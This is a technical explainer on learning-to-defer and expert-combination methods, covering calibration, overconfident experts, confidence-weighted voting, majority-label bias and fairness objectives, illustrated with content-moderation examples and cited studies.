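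Calibrating the experts' estimates also doesn't calibrate the classifier's estimates, which the system compares with them. In another of Verma and Nalisnick's tests, the one-vs-all system had a calibration error of 1.7 points for the expert but 6.9 for the classifier. One-vs-all scores each label separately, so the label probabilities don't have to add up to one. Montreuil and colleagues point out that several labels can be above 50% at once, which makes the highest an unreliable number to compare with an expert's accuracy.

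The asymmetric softmax avoids this, but its expert estimates still depend on the labels' scores. On the joke in dialect, suppose the exponentials of the scores are 0.74 and 0.26 for the two labels and 1.47 for Ben, which gives him the correct estimate of 0.85. If the second label's exponential falls to 0.13, the classifier's probability for its answer rises from 0.74 to 0.85, and Ben's estimate rises to 0.92 even though his own score hasn't changed.

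The classifier's training also depends on the experts' estimates. Montreuil and colleagues show that the update for a label other than the highest-scoring one includes the sum of the errors in all the experts' estimates. If ten experts each have an estimate of 0.80 and all get a post wrong, these errors add up to 8, while the classifier's own error contributes at most 1. With two labels, the update then strongly raises the score of the lower-scoring label, even if that label is false.

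Montreuil and colleagues tested near-duplicate simulated experts on CIFAR-10. The accuracy of the classifier trained with the asymmetric softmax fell from 83% with 8 experts to 68% with 32, while a classifier trained alone stayed at about 91%. The decoupled loss they propose, which applies a softmax to the labels only and gives each expert a separate probability, kept the classifier at about 91% with all three pool sizes they tried.

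## Experts who are confident and often wrong

Standard learning-to-defer systems train only on whether each expert's answer was right, so a moderator cannot gain weight by sounding sure.

Other systems let stated confidence influence decisions. Some average the probabilities that experts give, and some adopt the answer of whoever is most confident. A manager may also set the weights by hand and favour colleagues who are senior or sound certain. If the expert is another model, the system can use confidence to route cases before the expert answers. One baseline in *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) predicts the expert's highest class probability and favours deferral when that probability exceeds the classifier's own. This rule sends cases to an overconfident expert regardless of how often it is wrong.

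### Two experts who disagree

Suppose Ivan and Julia attach a probability to every answer. Ivan always assigns his answer a 95% probability and is right 60% of the time. Julia always assigns hers 70% and is right 70% of the time. Half of all posts are offensive, each expert is equally accurate on both labels, and their mistakes are independent.

Suppose Ivan always reports 95% confidence but is right on 60% of posts, while Julia always reports 70% and is right on 70%. Ivan calls a post offensive and Julia calls it harmless. Her 70% for "not offensive" is 30% for "offensive", so the plain average is (0.95 + 0.30)/2 = 62.5%, and the platform removes the post. But if their errors are independent, Ivan is right and Julia wrong on 0.60 × 0.30 = 18% of posts, while the reverse happens on 0.40 × 0.70 = 28%. Ivan is right in only 18/46 = 39% of their disagreements. Averaging gives his answer in all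 of them, so it is right 60% of the time overall, and the platform would do better to ask Julia alone.

| Method of combining the two answers | Probability of "offensive" |
|---|---|
| Average of the stated probabilities | 62.5% |
| Product of the stated odds | 89% |
| Average, with Ivan's 95% replaced by 60% | 45% |
| Product of the odds, with the same replacement | 39% |

Multiplying the odds is the best rule for independent experts, but only if the probabilities are calibrated. With Ivan's stated 95%, it gives a worse result than the plain average.

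Moderately unequal weights don't solve the problem. The weighted average favours Ivan's answer whenever his share of the weight is above 0.20/0.65, or 31%. A manager who gave Julia twice as much weight as Ivan would still get Ivan's answer every time, because Ivan's share would be 33%.

### How training on outcomes corrects the weights

Suppose the two weights add up to 1, and training minimizes the negative logarithm of the probability that the weighted average gives to the true label. With enough labelled posts, Ivan's weight settles at about 0.17. The average for the disputed post is then 41%, close to the true 39%, and the combined prediction matches Julia's answer.

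Early in training, the committee of Keswani and colleagues can favour Ivan, much as it can favour an overconfident classifier. If the experts give probabilities instead of voting 0 or 1, and all weights start at zero, Ivan gains weight slightly faster than Julia because he gives the true label an average probability of 0.59, compared with her 0.58. Further training reverses the order, and the loss is lowest when Ivan's weight is about 0.22 and Julia's is about 0.96.

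A short record may not show which expert is better. The chance that Ivan has at least as many correct answers as Julia is 40% after ten posts each and about 8% after 100 posts each.

A weight shared across topics can prevent the correction even with unlimited data. Suppose plain insults and jokes in dialect are equally common. Ivan is right on 90% of the insults and 60% of the jokes, and Julia is right on 70% of each. If each expert has a single weight, training gives Ivan about 0.48. This is above the 0.31 he needs for his answer to prevail, so it prevails on both kinds of post and the average is right 75% of the time. Separate weights for each topic would let Ivan decide the insults and Julia the jokes, raising accuracy to 80%.

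### Pairs who share their confidence

Ignoring confidence also discards useful information, because people often know when they are unsure. In *Optimally interacting minds*, Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2010) showed pairs of people two brief displays, each with six striped patches. One patch in one display had slightly higher contrast than the rest. Each person first chose alone which display contained it, and pairs who disagreed talked until they reached a joint answer. The researchers measured sensitivity by how sharply a person's choices changed as the contrast difference grew.

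In the first experiment, the two members of each pair had similar sensitivity, and the 15 pairs did better than their more sensitive members. In another experiment, 14 pairs could share only their choices, and when they disagreed, one member picked at random made the final decision. These pairs did not outperform their better member, even though they learned the correct answer after every trial. Another 11 pairs could talk but never learned the correct answers, and they still outperformed their better member. So in this task, knowing who had been right in the past could not replace knowing how sure each person was on the current trial.

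The results fitted a model in which partners share their confidence accurately and the pair's sensitivity is

(s₁ + s₂)/√2,

where s₁ and s₂ are the members' own sensitivities. Two equally sensitive people gain 41%. But if one member's sensitivity is less than √2 − 1, or about 41%, of the other's, the pair does worse than its better member. At a quarter, the loss is 12%. Bahrami and colleagues tested this with 11 pairs by secretly adding noise to the displays. When only one member's display was noisy, the pairs no longer reliably beat their better member. In most cases where one member was less than 40% as sensitive as the other, they did worse.

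Following the more confident person has a similar limit. *Does interaction matter?* found that this rule was as accurate as discussion when people were nearly equally reliable, but less accurate when their reliability differed.

### When most people are wrong

Confidence can also mislead when no one is more overconfident than anyone else. In *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, Koriat (2012) had 38 people do the contrast task alone and rate how sure they were of each answer, then paired them up. He rescaled the ratings so that everyone had the same average and spread, which removes the advantage of someone like Ivan who is always sure. On each trial, the more confident member's answer counted as the pair's.

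In a later part of the study, participants judged which of two lines was longer or which of two shapes was larger. The 39 pairs were chosen to include many that most people get wrong.

| Items | Better member | More confident answer | Less confident answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast task | 67.8% | 69.9% | 64.9% |
| Lines and shapes that most people got right | 82.5% | 85.9% | 79.2% |
| Lines and shapes that most people got wrong | 26.6% | 19.9% | 31.9% |

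According to Koriat, people are more confident in common answers, whether or not those answers are correct. People draw on the same cues, and they feel sure when the cues that come to mind agree. Someone who picks Sydney over Canberra as the capital of Australia is therefore likely to be more confident than someone who picks Canberra.

On the lines and shapes, choosing the more confident answer was 3.4 points more accurate than the better member when most people were right, and 6.7 points less accurate when most were wrong. At those rates, choosing by confidence lowers overall accuracy once more than about a third of the items are misleading. The study doesn't show how common such items are in ordinary work. In moderation, a likely example is a greeting in dialect that most moderators read as an insult.

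The members of Koriat's pairs never met each other, but a review in *How trait confidence and communication shape dyadic decision outcomes and confidence matching* reports that people in pairs keep relying on confidence even when it misleads them.

Calibrating each expert's average confidence would not fix this, since Koriat had already equalized the averages. A learning-to-defer system could learn that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy on dialect posts, but only if its features distinguish those posts and its records include enough true labels.

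### Answers that are more popular than people expect

In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) prove that no rule based only on votes and confidence can always find the right answer, even if everyone reasons perfectly. In their example, a simple model of ideal respondents produces identical votes and confidence when asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania (it isn't) and whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina (it is).

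| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Share who vote "yes" | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those who vote "yes" | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those who vote "no" | 83% | 83% |
| Average prediction of the "yes" share | 81% | 42% |
| Correct answer | No | Yes |

The two questions differ in how people expect others to vote. In the model, 95% would vote "yes" if Philadelphia were the capital, and 67% do so even though it isn't. Respondents know both figures but not which case is real, so they predict a "yes" vote between the two, at 81% on average. The actual vote of 67% is lower. For Columbia, which is the capital, 67% vote "yes" and only 17% would if it weren't, so the actual vote is higher than people predict. Prelec and colleagues therefore ask everyone to predict the vote, then choose the answer that is more popular than predicted, which is "no" for Philadelphia and "yes" for Columbia.

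They tested this on 490 items, including state capitals, dermatologists' judgements of skin lesions, and the prices of artworks. The method made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. On the 290 items for which people also gave their confidence, it made 24.2% fewer errors than a confidence-weighted vote. It also made 22.2% fewer than choosing the answer with the highest average confidence, but that difference was not statistically significant.

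The method needs no records of past accuracy, so a platform could use it on a new kind of post. But several people must judge the same post and answer an extra question, which makes the method expensive for routine moderation.

### Scoring experts on questions with known answers

Cooke's method, which dates from 1991, weights experts by how well their stated probabilities match the answers to a set of test questions. Zheng and Zhang (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement*, adapt it to language models. An expert's score s is the average logarithm of the probability that the expert gave to the correct answer. The expert's weight is

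e^(τs) / (sum of e^(τs) over all the experts),

where τ controls how strongly the weights favour high scores. Zheng and Zhang calculate separate scores for each subject, which avoids the problem of a shared weight.

The logarithmic score penalizes confident mistakes heavily. When Ivan is wrong, he has assigned the correct answer a probability of 5% and loses 3.0 points, while Julia loses 1.2 points for a mistake. With ten test questions each, Ivan has a 24% chance of getting more answers right than Julia, but only a 9% chance of getting a better logarithmic score.

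With unlimited test questions, Ivan's score would be −1.23 and Julia's −0.61. At τ = 1, Zheng and Zhang's default, their weights would be 0.35 and 0.65. Ivan's answer would still prevail, because the method reduces his weight but doesn't correct his stated 95%, and the weighted average for the disputed post is 53% "offensive". Julia's answer prevails only if τ is above about 1.3.

Zheng and Zhang tested the weights on seven language models of varying ability, using a fifth of the questions in each subject for scoring. MMLU and MMLU-Pro are sets of multiple-choice questions. A "confident error" is a wrong answer to which a model assigned a probability above 70%.

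| Method | MMLU accuracy | MMLU confident errors | MMLU-Pro accuracy | MMLU-Pro confident errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 93.5% | 3.3% | 88.0% | 3.3% |
| Majority vote | 92.3% | 3.2% | 84.2% | 5.0% |
| Equal average | 92.1% | 1.7% | 83.8% | 1.8% |
| Weighted by accuracy | 92.7% | 1.8% | 85.3% | 1.8% |
| Cooke-style weights | 94.3% | 1.7% | 87.8% | 1.8% |

Cooke-style weights combined the models most accurately, but averaging alone accounts for almost all of the reduction in confident errors. The best single model was slightly more accurate than any combination on the harder MMLU-Pro. The choice of weights mattered little on MMLU with three strong models of similar quality.

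### Combining a person's answer with a calibrated classifier

A system can also leave out what people say about their own certainty and use their past errors. Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers (2021), in *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration*, chose this approach because accurate self-assessment is difficult and takes time. They calibrate the classifier and count how often the person gives each answer for each true label. The probability of a label is then proportional to

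(classifier's calibrated probability for that label) × (how often the person gives this answer when that label is true).

Suppose the classifier gives the joke in dialect a 74% chance of being "offensive", and Ben, who is right on 85% of posts of either label, answers "not offensive". Multiplying each label's probability by the chance that Ben would give this answer if that label were correct gives 0.74 × 0.15 = 0.111 for "offensive" and 0.26 × 0.85 = 0.221 for "not offensive". The probability of "offensive" therefore falls to 0.111 / (0.111 + 0.221), or 33%, however confident Ben sounds.

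Kerrigan and colleagues combined people's answers with a classifier's. On one set of images, the combination got 2.9% wrong, compared with 4.6% for people alone and 6.1% for the classifier alone. On a noisier set, the error rates were 6.6% for the combination, 10.0% for people and 11.1% for the classifier. Ten labelled images were enough to fit the method well, partly because it starts by assuming that the person is about as accurate as the classifier.

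The formula assumes that, for a given true label, the person's answers are independent of the classifier's. Nalisnick and colleagues show that it can go wrong when both rely on the same information. If the 74% is the best possible estimate from the text, and a moderator uses only that text, the moderator's answer adds no information, but the formula would still move the estimate to 33% or 94%. In their tests on the noisier images, the best-calibrated classifier never produced the best combination. It did produce the best combination when the classifier saw only a picture of a skin lesion and a simulated human saw only the patient's age and sex and the lesion's location.

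### Learning what a confidence rating means

Stated confidence is safer to use once the system has learned how often an expert is right at each confidence level. The system would then treat Ivan's "95%" as 60%, and multiplying the odds would give the correct 39%.

In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (2022), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues learned such a mapping from 28,997 classifications of noisy images by 145 people, who rated their confidence in each as low, medium or high. Their model estimates where people draw the lines between the three ratings. It also estimates how far human and machine judgements are correlated, so it doesn't need Kerrigan and colleagues' independence assumption.

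The table shows the accuracy of a person combined with a classifier. In the "full model" columns, the combination also uses the classifier's probabilities and a correction for typical errors in each category.

| Image noise | Labels only | Labels and human confidence | Full model without human confidence | Full model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 89.5% | 90.3% | 92.8% | 93.3% |
| Low | 85.8% | 87.6% | 90.2% | 90.6% |
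| High | 76.9% | 81.5% | 84.4% | 85.0% |
| Highest | 63.6% | 68.6% | 73.8% | 74.8% |

Adding human confidence ratings raised accuracy by up to 5 percentage points when the system otherwise had only labels, but by at most 1 point when it already had the other information. The ratings are easy to collect, so even the smaller gain may be worthwhile.

Steyvers and colleagues used one mapping for everyone because they had few answers from each person. Such a mapping would treat Ivan's "high" like anyone else's. *Interpersonal alignment of neural evidence accumulation to social exchange of confidence* cites many studies in which the same expression of confidence meant very different things from different people. This is a reason to fit a separate mapping for each expert, but each mapping would then rely on one person's answers, split by confidence level. Each person in the image study classified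 200 images. If they had used the three ratings equally often, an accuracy of 70% at one level would have a margin of error of about 11 points, compared with 6 points for their overall accuracy.

### Language models as experts

Weighting language models' votes by the raw confidence ratings they give with their answers has had mixed results. In *Counting Moves, Weighing Voices* (2026), a group of models stated about 83% confidence on average and was right 73% of the time. A confidence-weighted vote was right 73.2% of the time, no better than an unweighted vote. By contrast, *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) sampled one small model 16 times per question and found that weighting the answers by stated confidence improved on a majority vote.

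The results may differ because a weighted vote needs confidence to be higher for right answers than for wrong answers to the same question. Good average calibration does not guarantee this, according to *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (2026). In that paper, weighting votes by confidence raised accuracy by 1.5 and 0.4 percentage points for models trained in two different ways, and lowered it by 0.8 points for models trained in a third. An accurate model can also have uninformative confidence. In *System Switch* (2026), the two most accurate models without task-specific training did no better when they handed over their least confident decisions than when they handed over random ones.

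When models discuss a question, the more confident ones may gain influence even though no one designed the weights. Bause, Niederle and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems are Mixtures of Experts*, found that a model's confidence relative to the others mainly determined how much it swayed the group. They also derived when following the most confident model beats a fixed-weight average. For this to happen, the accuracy that the average loses by giving weight to weaker models must exceed the loss from sometimes following the wrong model plus the benefit of averaging different views. Models that are overconfident when wrong increase the loss from following the wrong model.

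One remedy is to correct the ratings before voting. *MARGIN* (2026) multiplies each model's stated confidence by a calibration factor and adds up the results for each answer. A factor of 0.63 would turn Ivan's 95% into 60%, so Julia's 70% would win. But adding confidences gives weak experts too much influence. Two experts at 55% total 1.10 and outvote one at 95%. If the experts are independent, log-odds weighting would give the pair 0.40 and the single expert 2.94.

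*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses human reviews to learn, while in use, how accurate a model is at each confidence level. In the main example, a language model answers a question several times, and the number of matching answers sets the level. The system defers when the estimated accuracy at that level is below a threshold that depends on how many cases are already waiting. The levels don't need to be calibrated. If nearly unanimous answers turn out to be right only 60% of the time, the system treats them as 60% reliable.

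The system learns the correct answer only when it defers, so a few lucky answers could make it stop checking a level. Saketos and colleagues prevent this by using a cautious lower estimate of accuracy until enough reviews have come in. They prove that the total extra loss from learning grows only with the logarithm of the number of questions, if accuracy at every level is clearly above or below the threshold. Their proof assumes that the human reviewers are always right, so the method can correct for an overconfident model but not for a reviewer like Ivan.

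## Training labels and averages that favour biased experts

If a deferrer's training labels are majority votes by the experts it weights, training rewards those experts for agreeing with the majority. The deferrer then gives less weight to a moderator who is right when most colleagues are wrong.

Suppose Ben is right about 90% of greetings in dialect. Ana and Carla often read them as insults and are each right about only 40%. The three make their mistakes independently, and the platform uses their majority vote as the label.

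| | Right about the post | Agrees with the majority |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 40% | 76% |
| Ben | 90% | 66% |
| Carla | 40% | 76% |

A router trained on these labels would rank Ben last. More posts would not help, because the new labels would contain the same mistakes.

Research datasets have this weakness too. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) describes two standard datasets for learning to defer, one of galaxy images and one of tweets, whose "true" labels are majority votes by annotators. Keswani and colleagues took their tweets from the same collection, so the accuracy they measured is partly agreement with earlier annotators.

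### The closed pipeline

In their 2022 paper, Keswani and colleagues study a closed pipeline, in which the people who answer deferred cases also supply the training labels. Their example is a company that wants to automate part of its hiring but has no suitable data, so it asks its own employees to judge the first applicants. The system then works as follows:

1. A case arrives, and the deferrer gives the classifier and each expert a weight. The weights add up to 1.
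2. The system takes a weighted vote of all the members, or draws a few of them at random in proportion to their weights and follows the majority.
3. It stores the result as the label for that case.
4. After a batch of cases, it trains the classifier and the deferrer on the stored labels. Members who agreed with a label gain weight, and the others lose it.

Suppose 30 of 40 moderators guess on dialect posts and are always right on other posts, while the remaining 10 do the reverse. All start with equal weights, and the system asks one moderator per post. Accuracy is 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 87.5% on other posts and 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 62.5% on dialect posts.

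According to Claim 2.3 of the paper, training does not narrow this 25-point gap on average. The system stores the answer of whichever moderator it asked as the label, so that moderator always counts as correct. In the proof, the chosen moderator's weight rises by δ and each of the others' falls by δ/39. With δ = 0.01, accuracy on dialect posts rises by 0.38 percentage points if the system asks someone who knows the dialect, and falls by 0.13 points if it asks someone who guesses. The fall is three times as likely, so the average change is zero.

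The proof covers one step from equal weights, but the result holds for any number of steps. The update never depends on who was right, so every moderator has the same expected weight throughout. Weights still drift in individual runs, because a moderator whom the system asks early gains weight and is more likely to be asked again. If one moderator ends up with all the weight for dialect posts, there is a 75% chance that this person guesses on them, in which case accuracy on those posts would be 50%.

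Asking all 40 moderators would solve the problem in this example. The 30 who don't know the dialect guess independently, so their votes mostly cancel out, and the 10 who know it would make the majority right on about 95% of dialect posts. Training could then identify those 10. But if the other 30 all misread the same greeting as an insult, they would outvote the 10, and training would lower the weight of those who were right.

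### Starting weights from prior knowledge

As a remedy, Keswani and colleagues propose starting with unequal weights. The designer scores how well each expert suits each category of case and sets the starting weights in proportion to the scores. For content moderation, the scores could come from a survey of the dialects moderators write in, or from their answers on a few posts the designer has labelled by hand. In hiring, they could come from each employee's field.

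In the example with 40 moderators, if the designer gives a score of 1 to moderators who know a category and 0.2 to those who guess on it, starting accuracy rises from 62.5% to 81% on dialect posts and from 87.5% to 97% on the others. If the guessers score zero, starting accuracy is 100% on both kinds of post.

The paper proposes two ways to use the scores. Strict-Matching uses them to set the starting weights and then trains as usual. Smooth-Matching keeps mixing the scores into the learned weights, but their share shrinks as more cases arrive. The designer chooses how many cases it takes for that share to fall to one half.

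According to Theorem 2.5, if the most accurate expert also has the largest starting weight, that weight rises on average. The proof depends only on the system asking one expert at a time, choosing the one with the largest weight most often, and counting that expert as correct, not on the expert's accuracy. An inaccurate expert with the same starting weight would gain just as much, so this kind of training can't correct a mistaken prior.

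Prior knowledge can also overlook a good expert. Theorem 2.6 concerns an expert who is always right about a category but starts with a small weight ε, in a system that has m members and asks k of them. It states that this expert gains weight on average if accurate experts together hold more than half the weight and

ε > 1 − (1 − k/(2m))^(1/k).

With 20 members and one asked per case, the threshold is 2.5%, half an equal share. This is too low because the proof overstates the reward. When the system asks one member, the proof's update gives an average change proportional to mε − 1, so the expert gains weight only if ε is above 5%. An overlooked expert would usually start below that.

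An overlooked expert is much easier to discover if every expert answers every case. As long as experts who are always right hold more than half the weight, the stored labels are correct. The overlooked expert then gains weight whenever another expert makes a mistake, even if they started with a weight of zero.

### Tests with simulated experts

Keswani and colleagues tested the remedy on two clusters of points. A classifier could separate the labels in the first cluster but not in the second. One simulated expert was always right on the first cluster and right 20% of the time on the second, and the other expert's accuracies were reversed. The prior scores only weakly favoured the more accurate expert in each cluster, by 0.6 to 0.4.

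In one run, Strict-Matching reached an accuracy of 0.92, with 0.85 on the first cluster and 0.99 on the second. The classifier made about 80% of the decisions in the first cluster, so the system had also learned to rely less on people. With equal scores for everyone, accuracy was 0.60, the same as asking one of the two experts at random. Smooth-Matching reached at most about 0.75, no better than the best possible classifier alone.

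A larger test used tweets and 40 simulated experts. Thirty experts were mainly familiar with posts that were not in African-American English, and ten with posts that were. Each expert was 30 percentage points less accurate on the less familiar kind. The prior scores identified only two suitable experts for each kind of post. The system drew five experts according to their weights and used the majority's answer. Strict-Matching was right on 82% of posts, compared with 79% for five experts drawn at random.

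Under this design, five random experts should be right on about 88% of posts outside African-American English and 66% of posts in it, but the paper reports 66% outside it and 87% in it. The group names are probably swapped, since the paper also reports that African-American English makes up 64% of the collection, while the 2021 paper reported 36%. Whether or not they are swapped, Strict-Matching raised accuracy from 66% to 72% on the group with lower accuracy and from 87% to 88% on the other.

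### Correct labels and unequal groups

Even when the labels are correct, an expert who is more accurate on the larger group can get too much weight on the smaller one. Suppose 80% of posts are in standard English and 20% are in dialect. Karim is right on 95% of the standard posts and 60% of the dialect posts, while Lena is right on 80% of the standard posts and 95% of the dialect posts. If the features don't distinguish the two kinds of post, the deferrer can only compare the experts' overall accuracy, which is 88% for Karim and 83% for Lena. It therefore sends every post to Karim, who gets 40% of the dialect posts wrong.

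Keswani and colleagues (2021) offer two objectives that give smaller groups more influence. The balanced objective adds each group's average loss, so the two groups count equally. In this example, each dialect post would count four times as much as a standard one. The worst-group objective, which they call minimax-fair, minimizes the loss of whichever group has the higher loss.

The table applies both ideas to accuracy instead of loss.

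| Routing | Standard posts | Dialect posts | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest overall accuracy: always Karim | 95% | 60% | 88% |
| Balanced: always Lena | 80% | 95% | 83% |
| Worst-group: Lena for a random 70% of posts | 84.5% | 84.5% | 84.5% |
| Karim for standard posts, Lena for dialect | 95% | 95% | 95% |

Both objectives improve results for dialect users but worsen them for everyone else. The results in the last row are better for both groups, but achieving them requires features that reveal the dialect.

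Training with either objective requires the group of each past post, but the finished system doesn't need the group of a new one. Its decisions may still reveal that group. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* warns that in a system for loan applications, the pattern of deferrals could leak demographic information.

Sun, Ramírez Díaz and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Reducing Biases in Combining Multiple Experts Online*, keep separate expert weights for each group and each true label. They aim for equalized odds, where people with the same true label face the same error rate whatever their group. They prove that a system can come close to equalized odds without losing much overall performance.

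### Twenty biased experts

Keswani and colleagues tested both objectives on about 25,000 tweets with 20 simulated experts. Fifteen experts were less accurate on tweets in African-American English, and the other five on the remaining tweets. They drew each expert's accuracy on its better group of tweets at random between 60% and 100%, then drew its accuracy on the other group at random between 60% and that first number.

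| Method | Overall | African-American English | Other posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| Plain joint training | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| Balanced objective | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| Worst-group objective | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Li and Liu's method | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.97 |

The plain system did worse on posts outside African-American English, although most of the experts were better at those. The classifier's accuracy shows a similar gap, so the table doesn't show a biased majority of experts harming the group they understand less well. A later passage gives the classifier's accuracy as 84% on African-American English and 91% on other posts, the reverse of the order in the table.

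The worst-group objective raised overall accuracy by six percentage points. This is surprising because plain training is already designed to minimise average loss, and if it had reached that minimum, no other objective could have produced a lower average loss. Either plain training hadn't reached the minimum after 100 steps, or lower loss didn't reliably mean higher accuracy. The researchers didn't test which explanation is right, so the gain may be due more to how they trained the systems than to protecting the worse-off group.

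Li and Liu's method sends every post to the experts with the best overall records. It beat both plain joint training and the balanced objective because the best simulated experts were good on both groups. Its drawback is that a few experts handle all the posts.

With real crowdworkers, the choice of objective made no clear difference. Plain training and the worst-group objective both reached 85% accuracy overall, with 83% on posts in African-American English and 87% on other posts. The balanced objective reached 84%, with 81% and 87%. Keswani and colleagues suggest that the system may have needed more answers from each person.

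### What the minimax theorem guarantees

Theorem 2.5 of the 2021 paper states that, with two groups, the gap between the groups' losses is no larger under the worst-group solution than under plain training. This is easy to show when the same group is worse off under both. Compared with plain training, the worst-group solution can't raise that group's loss or lower the average loss. The other group's loss must therefore stay the same or rise, so the gap can't widen.

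The proof is incomplete when the two solutions leave different groups worse off. In that case, it holds only if the group that is worse off under the worst-group solution makes up at most half of the data, or if the loss is jointly convex. The committee's loss is not jointly convex.

A small example shows how the theorem can fail. Suppose 80% of posts belong to group A and 20% to group B, and only two systems are available.

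| | Loss on group A | Loss on group B | Average loss | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System 1 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.10 |
| System 2 | 0.59 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 0.30 |

Plain training selects System 1 because its average loss is lower. The worst-group objective selects System 2 because its worst-group loss is 0.59, compared with 0.60 for System 1, and the gap triples.

Even where the proof holds, it compares exact minima, so it doesn't cover a network whose training stops early. It also concerns the logarithmic loss, and a smaller gap in loss can come with a larger gap in accuracy. It guarantees only that the gap in loss won't grow, so the worse-off group may still do badly.

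Tests on medical images suggest caution about worst-group objectives. Zhang, Masroor and colleagues (2026), in *People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human–AI Cooperation*, compared methods on four datasets. Their score combines accuracy with equality between groups, averaged over different amounts of work by clinicians. On three of the four datasets, a classifier trained with a worst-group objective scored lower than one trained in the ordinary way. On mammograms, it scored 80.5, compared with 84.2 for ordinary training.

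Zhang and colleagues' own system trains a separate classifier for each group of patients. A gate then decides from the image alone which classifiers to use and whether to consult a clinician. The system scored highest on all four datasets, including 89.7 on mammograms. But the clinicians were simulated, and on three datasets they were equally accurate for both groups, so the results on those three show how the system handles unequal classifiers, not biased experts.

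### Rare classes

A class of cases, like a group of users, can be small. *CLEAR* (2026) combines models instead of people, and the best expert depends on the class. A model trained on the original data may do better on common classes, while one trained on a more balanced sample may recognize rare ones better.

Rare classes also affect which cases reach people. Pesenti and colleagues trained three deferral methods on chest X-rays, 3.21% of which showed a collapsed lung. When the systems deferred about 10% of all scans, they deferred between 38% and 48% of those with a collapsed lung. This may be sensible if the classifier is weak on these scans. If the condition is equally rare in the test data, they still make up only about 12% to 16% of the scans that people receive.

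An uneven mix of cases can make people less accurate. Pesenti and colleagues asked 226 people to classify 150 galaxies each as smooth or not smooth. When half of the images were smooth, people classified 72% of the smooth ones correctly. When 90% were smooth, they classified only 62% of them correctly. The researchers suggest that people expect a more even mix and start to doubt themselves after a long run of identical answers, though they describe the evidence as exploratory. A router that changes the mix of cases each expert sees can therefore change the accuracies it relies on.

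### Experts who are rarely the best choice

A router can neglect a specialist even when the groups and classes are balanced, if another expert is the best choice for most cases. *Optimized Deferral for Imbalanced Settings* (Cortes, Mao and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem with fixed models as the experts. Its method, MILD, gives each expert a margin and divides score differences by that margin in the loss. In theory, the best margin grows with the cube root of the number of training cases that favour the expert. Other things being equal, an expert favoured in one eighth as many cases gets half the margin, so the loss counts the same shortfall in that expert's score twice as heavily.

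Cortes and colleagues tested MILD on mathematics and history questions with three language models of different sizes. Judged only by errors, the largest model was the best choice for 82.2% of questions. The earlier two-stage method of Mao and colleagues sent it 99.6% of questions, while MILD sent it 83.3%. But MILD's error rate was 42.5%, barely below the earlier method's 43.8%, and the standard deviation across runs was 8 points. MILD sent each model about the right number of questions, but it may not have matched individual questions to the best model.

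The benefit was clearer when larger models also had a higher cost. The largest model was then the best choice for 31.2% of questions. MILD sent 17.9% of questions to that model, while the earlier method sent them all to the smallest. The average loss, which combines errors and costs, was 0.813 with MILD and 0.928 with the earlier method.

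## Too few, selective or outdated records of each expert

If a moderator is right 77% of the time, their accuracy on a sample of 50 posts will typically differ from 77% by about 6 percentage points. This is the standard error, √(0.77 × 0.23/50). With 100 posts it is still about 4 points.

The best record among many moderators is usually a lucky one. If 20 moderators all have a true accuracy of 77% and judge 50 posts each, the best record among them will average about 87.5%. With 170 such moderators, it will average about 92%, so a system that uses raw records as accuracy estimates will overestimate the top moderator's accuracy by about 15 percentage points on average.

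Real moderators do differ in accuracy. Keswani and colleagues recruited 170 crowdworkers, whose records had a spread of 13 points around the average, about twice what chance alone would produce. But the highest records are still partly due to luck. If each worker had answered 50 posts, the best estimate of the top scorer's true accuracy would be about 94%, below their record of 98%.

A platform needs long records to distinguish between moderators of similar accuracy. If one moderator is right 80% of the time and another 75%, the platform needs about 380 answers from each to have a 95% chance that the more accurate moderator has the better record.

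A deferrer also has to estimate each expert's accuracy separately for each kind of post, which leaves fewer answers behind each estimate. Most of the crowdworkers were more accurate on one dialect than on the other, by 7 to 9 points on average. But each labelled only 50 to 100 posts, split about evenly between the dialects. With so few answers, workers equally good at both would have a gap of about that size by chance, so the data can't show that individual workers specialize in a dialect.

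The top experts can be nearly tied even after thousands of answers. In *Probabilistic Learning to Defer*, Nguyen, Do and Carneiro (2025) used a collection of 7,240 microscope images of mouse bone that eight annotators had each labelled. The annotator with the highest accuracy on the training images, 86.6%, was right on only 84.5% of the test images. Another annotator, who trailed by 0.05 percentage points in training, had the highest test accuracy, 87.6%.

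### The crowdworker experiment

Keswani and colleagues paid each worker $4 for labelling 50 posts. With each post, workers saw a prediction of its dialect and chose among five descriptions, four of which counted as offensive. Agreement among the workers was low, at 0.27 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The researchers divided the posts into five parts and tested the system on each part after training it on the other four. A worker with 50 answers therefore contributed only about 40 to each round of training. The classifier alone was right on 78% of posts and the jointly trained system on 85%. A simple majority vote over all the answers to each post required no training and was right about 87% of the time.

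The 85% and the 87% are not strictly comparable, because the first is an average over five test parts, with a standard error of 3 points, and the second covers all the posts at once. The majority may therefore not be better, but the experiment gives no evidence that learned weights beat equal ones. The seven-point gain over the classifier may also reflect the classifier's small training set of fewer than 1,200 posts. In the earlier simulation, a classifier trained on about 20,000 tweets from the same collection reached 89% alone, although on a different mix of posts.

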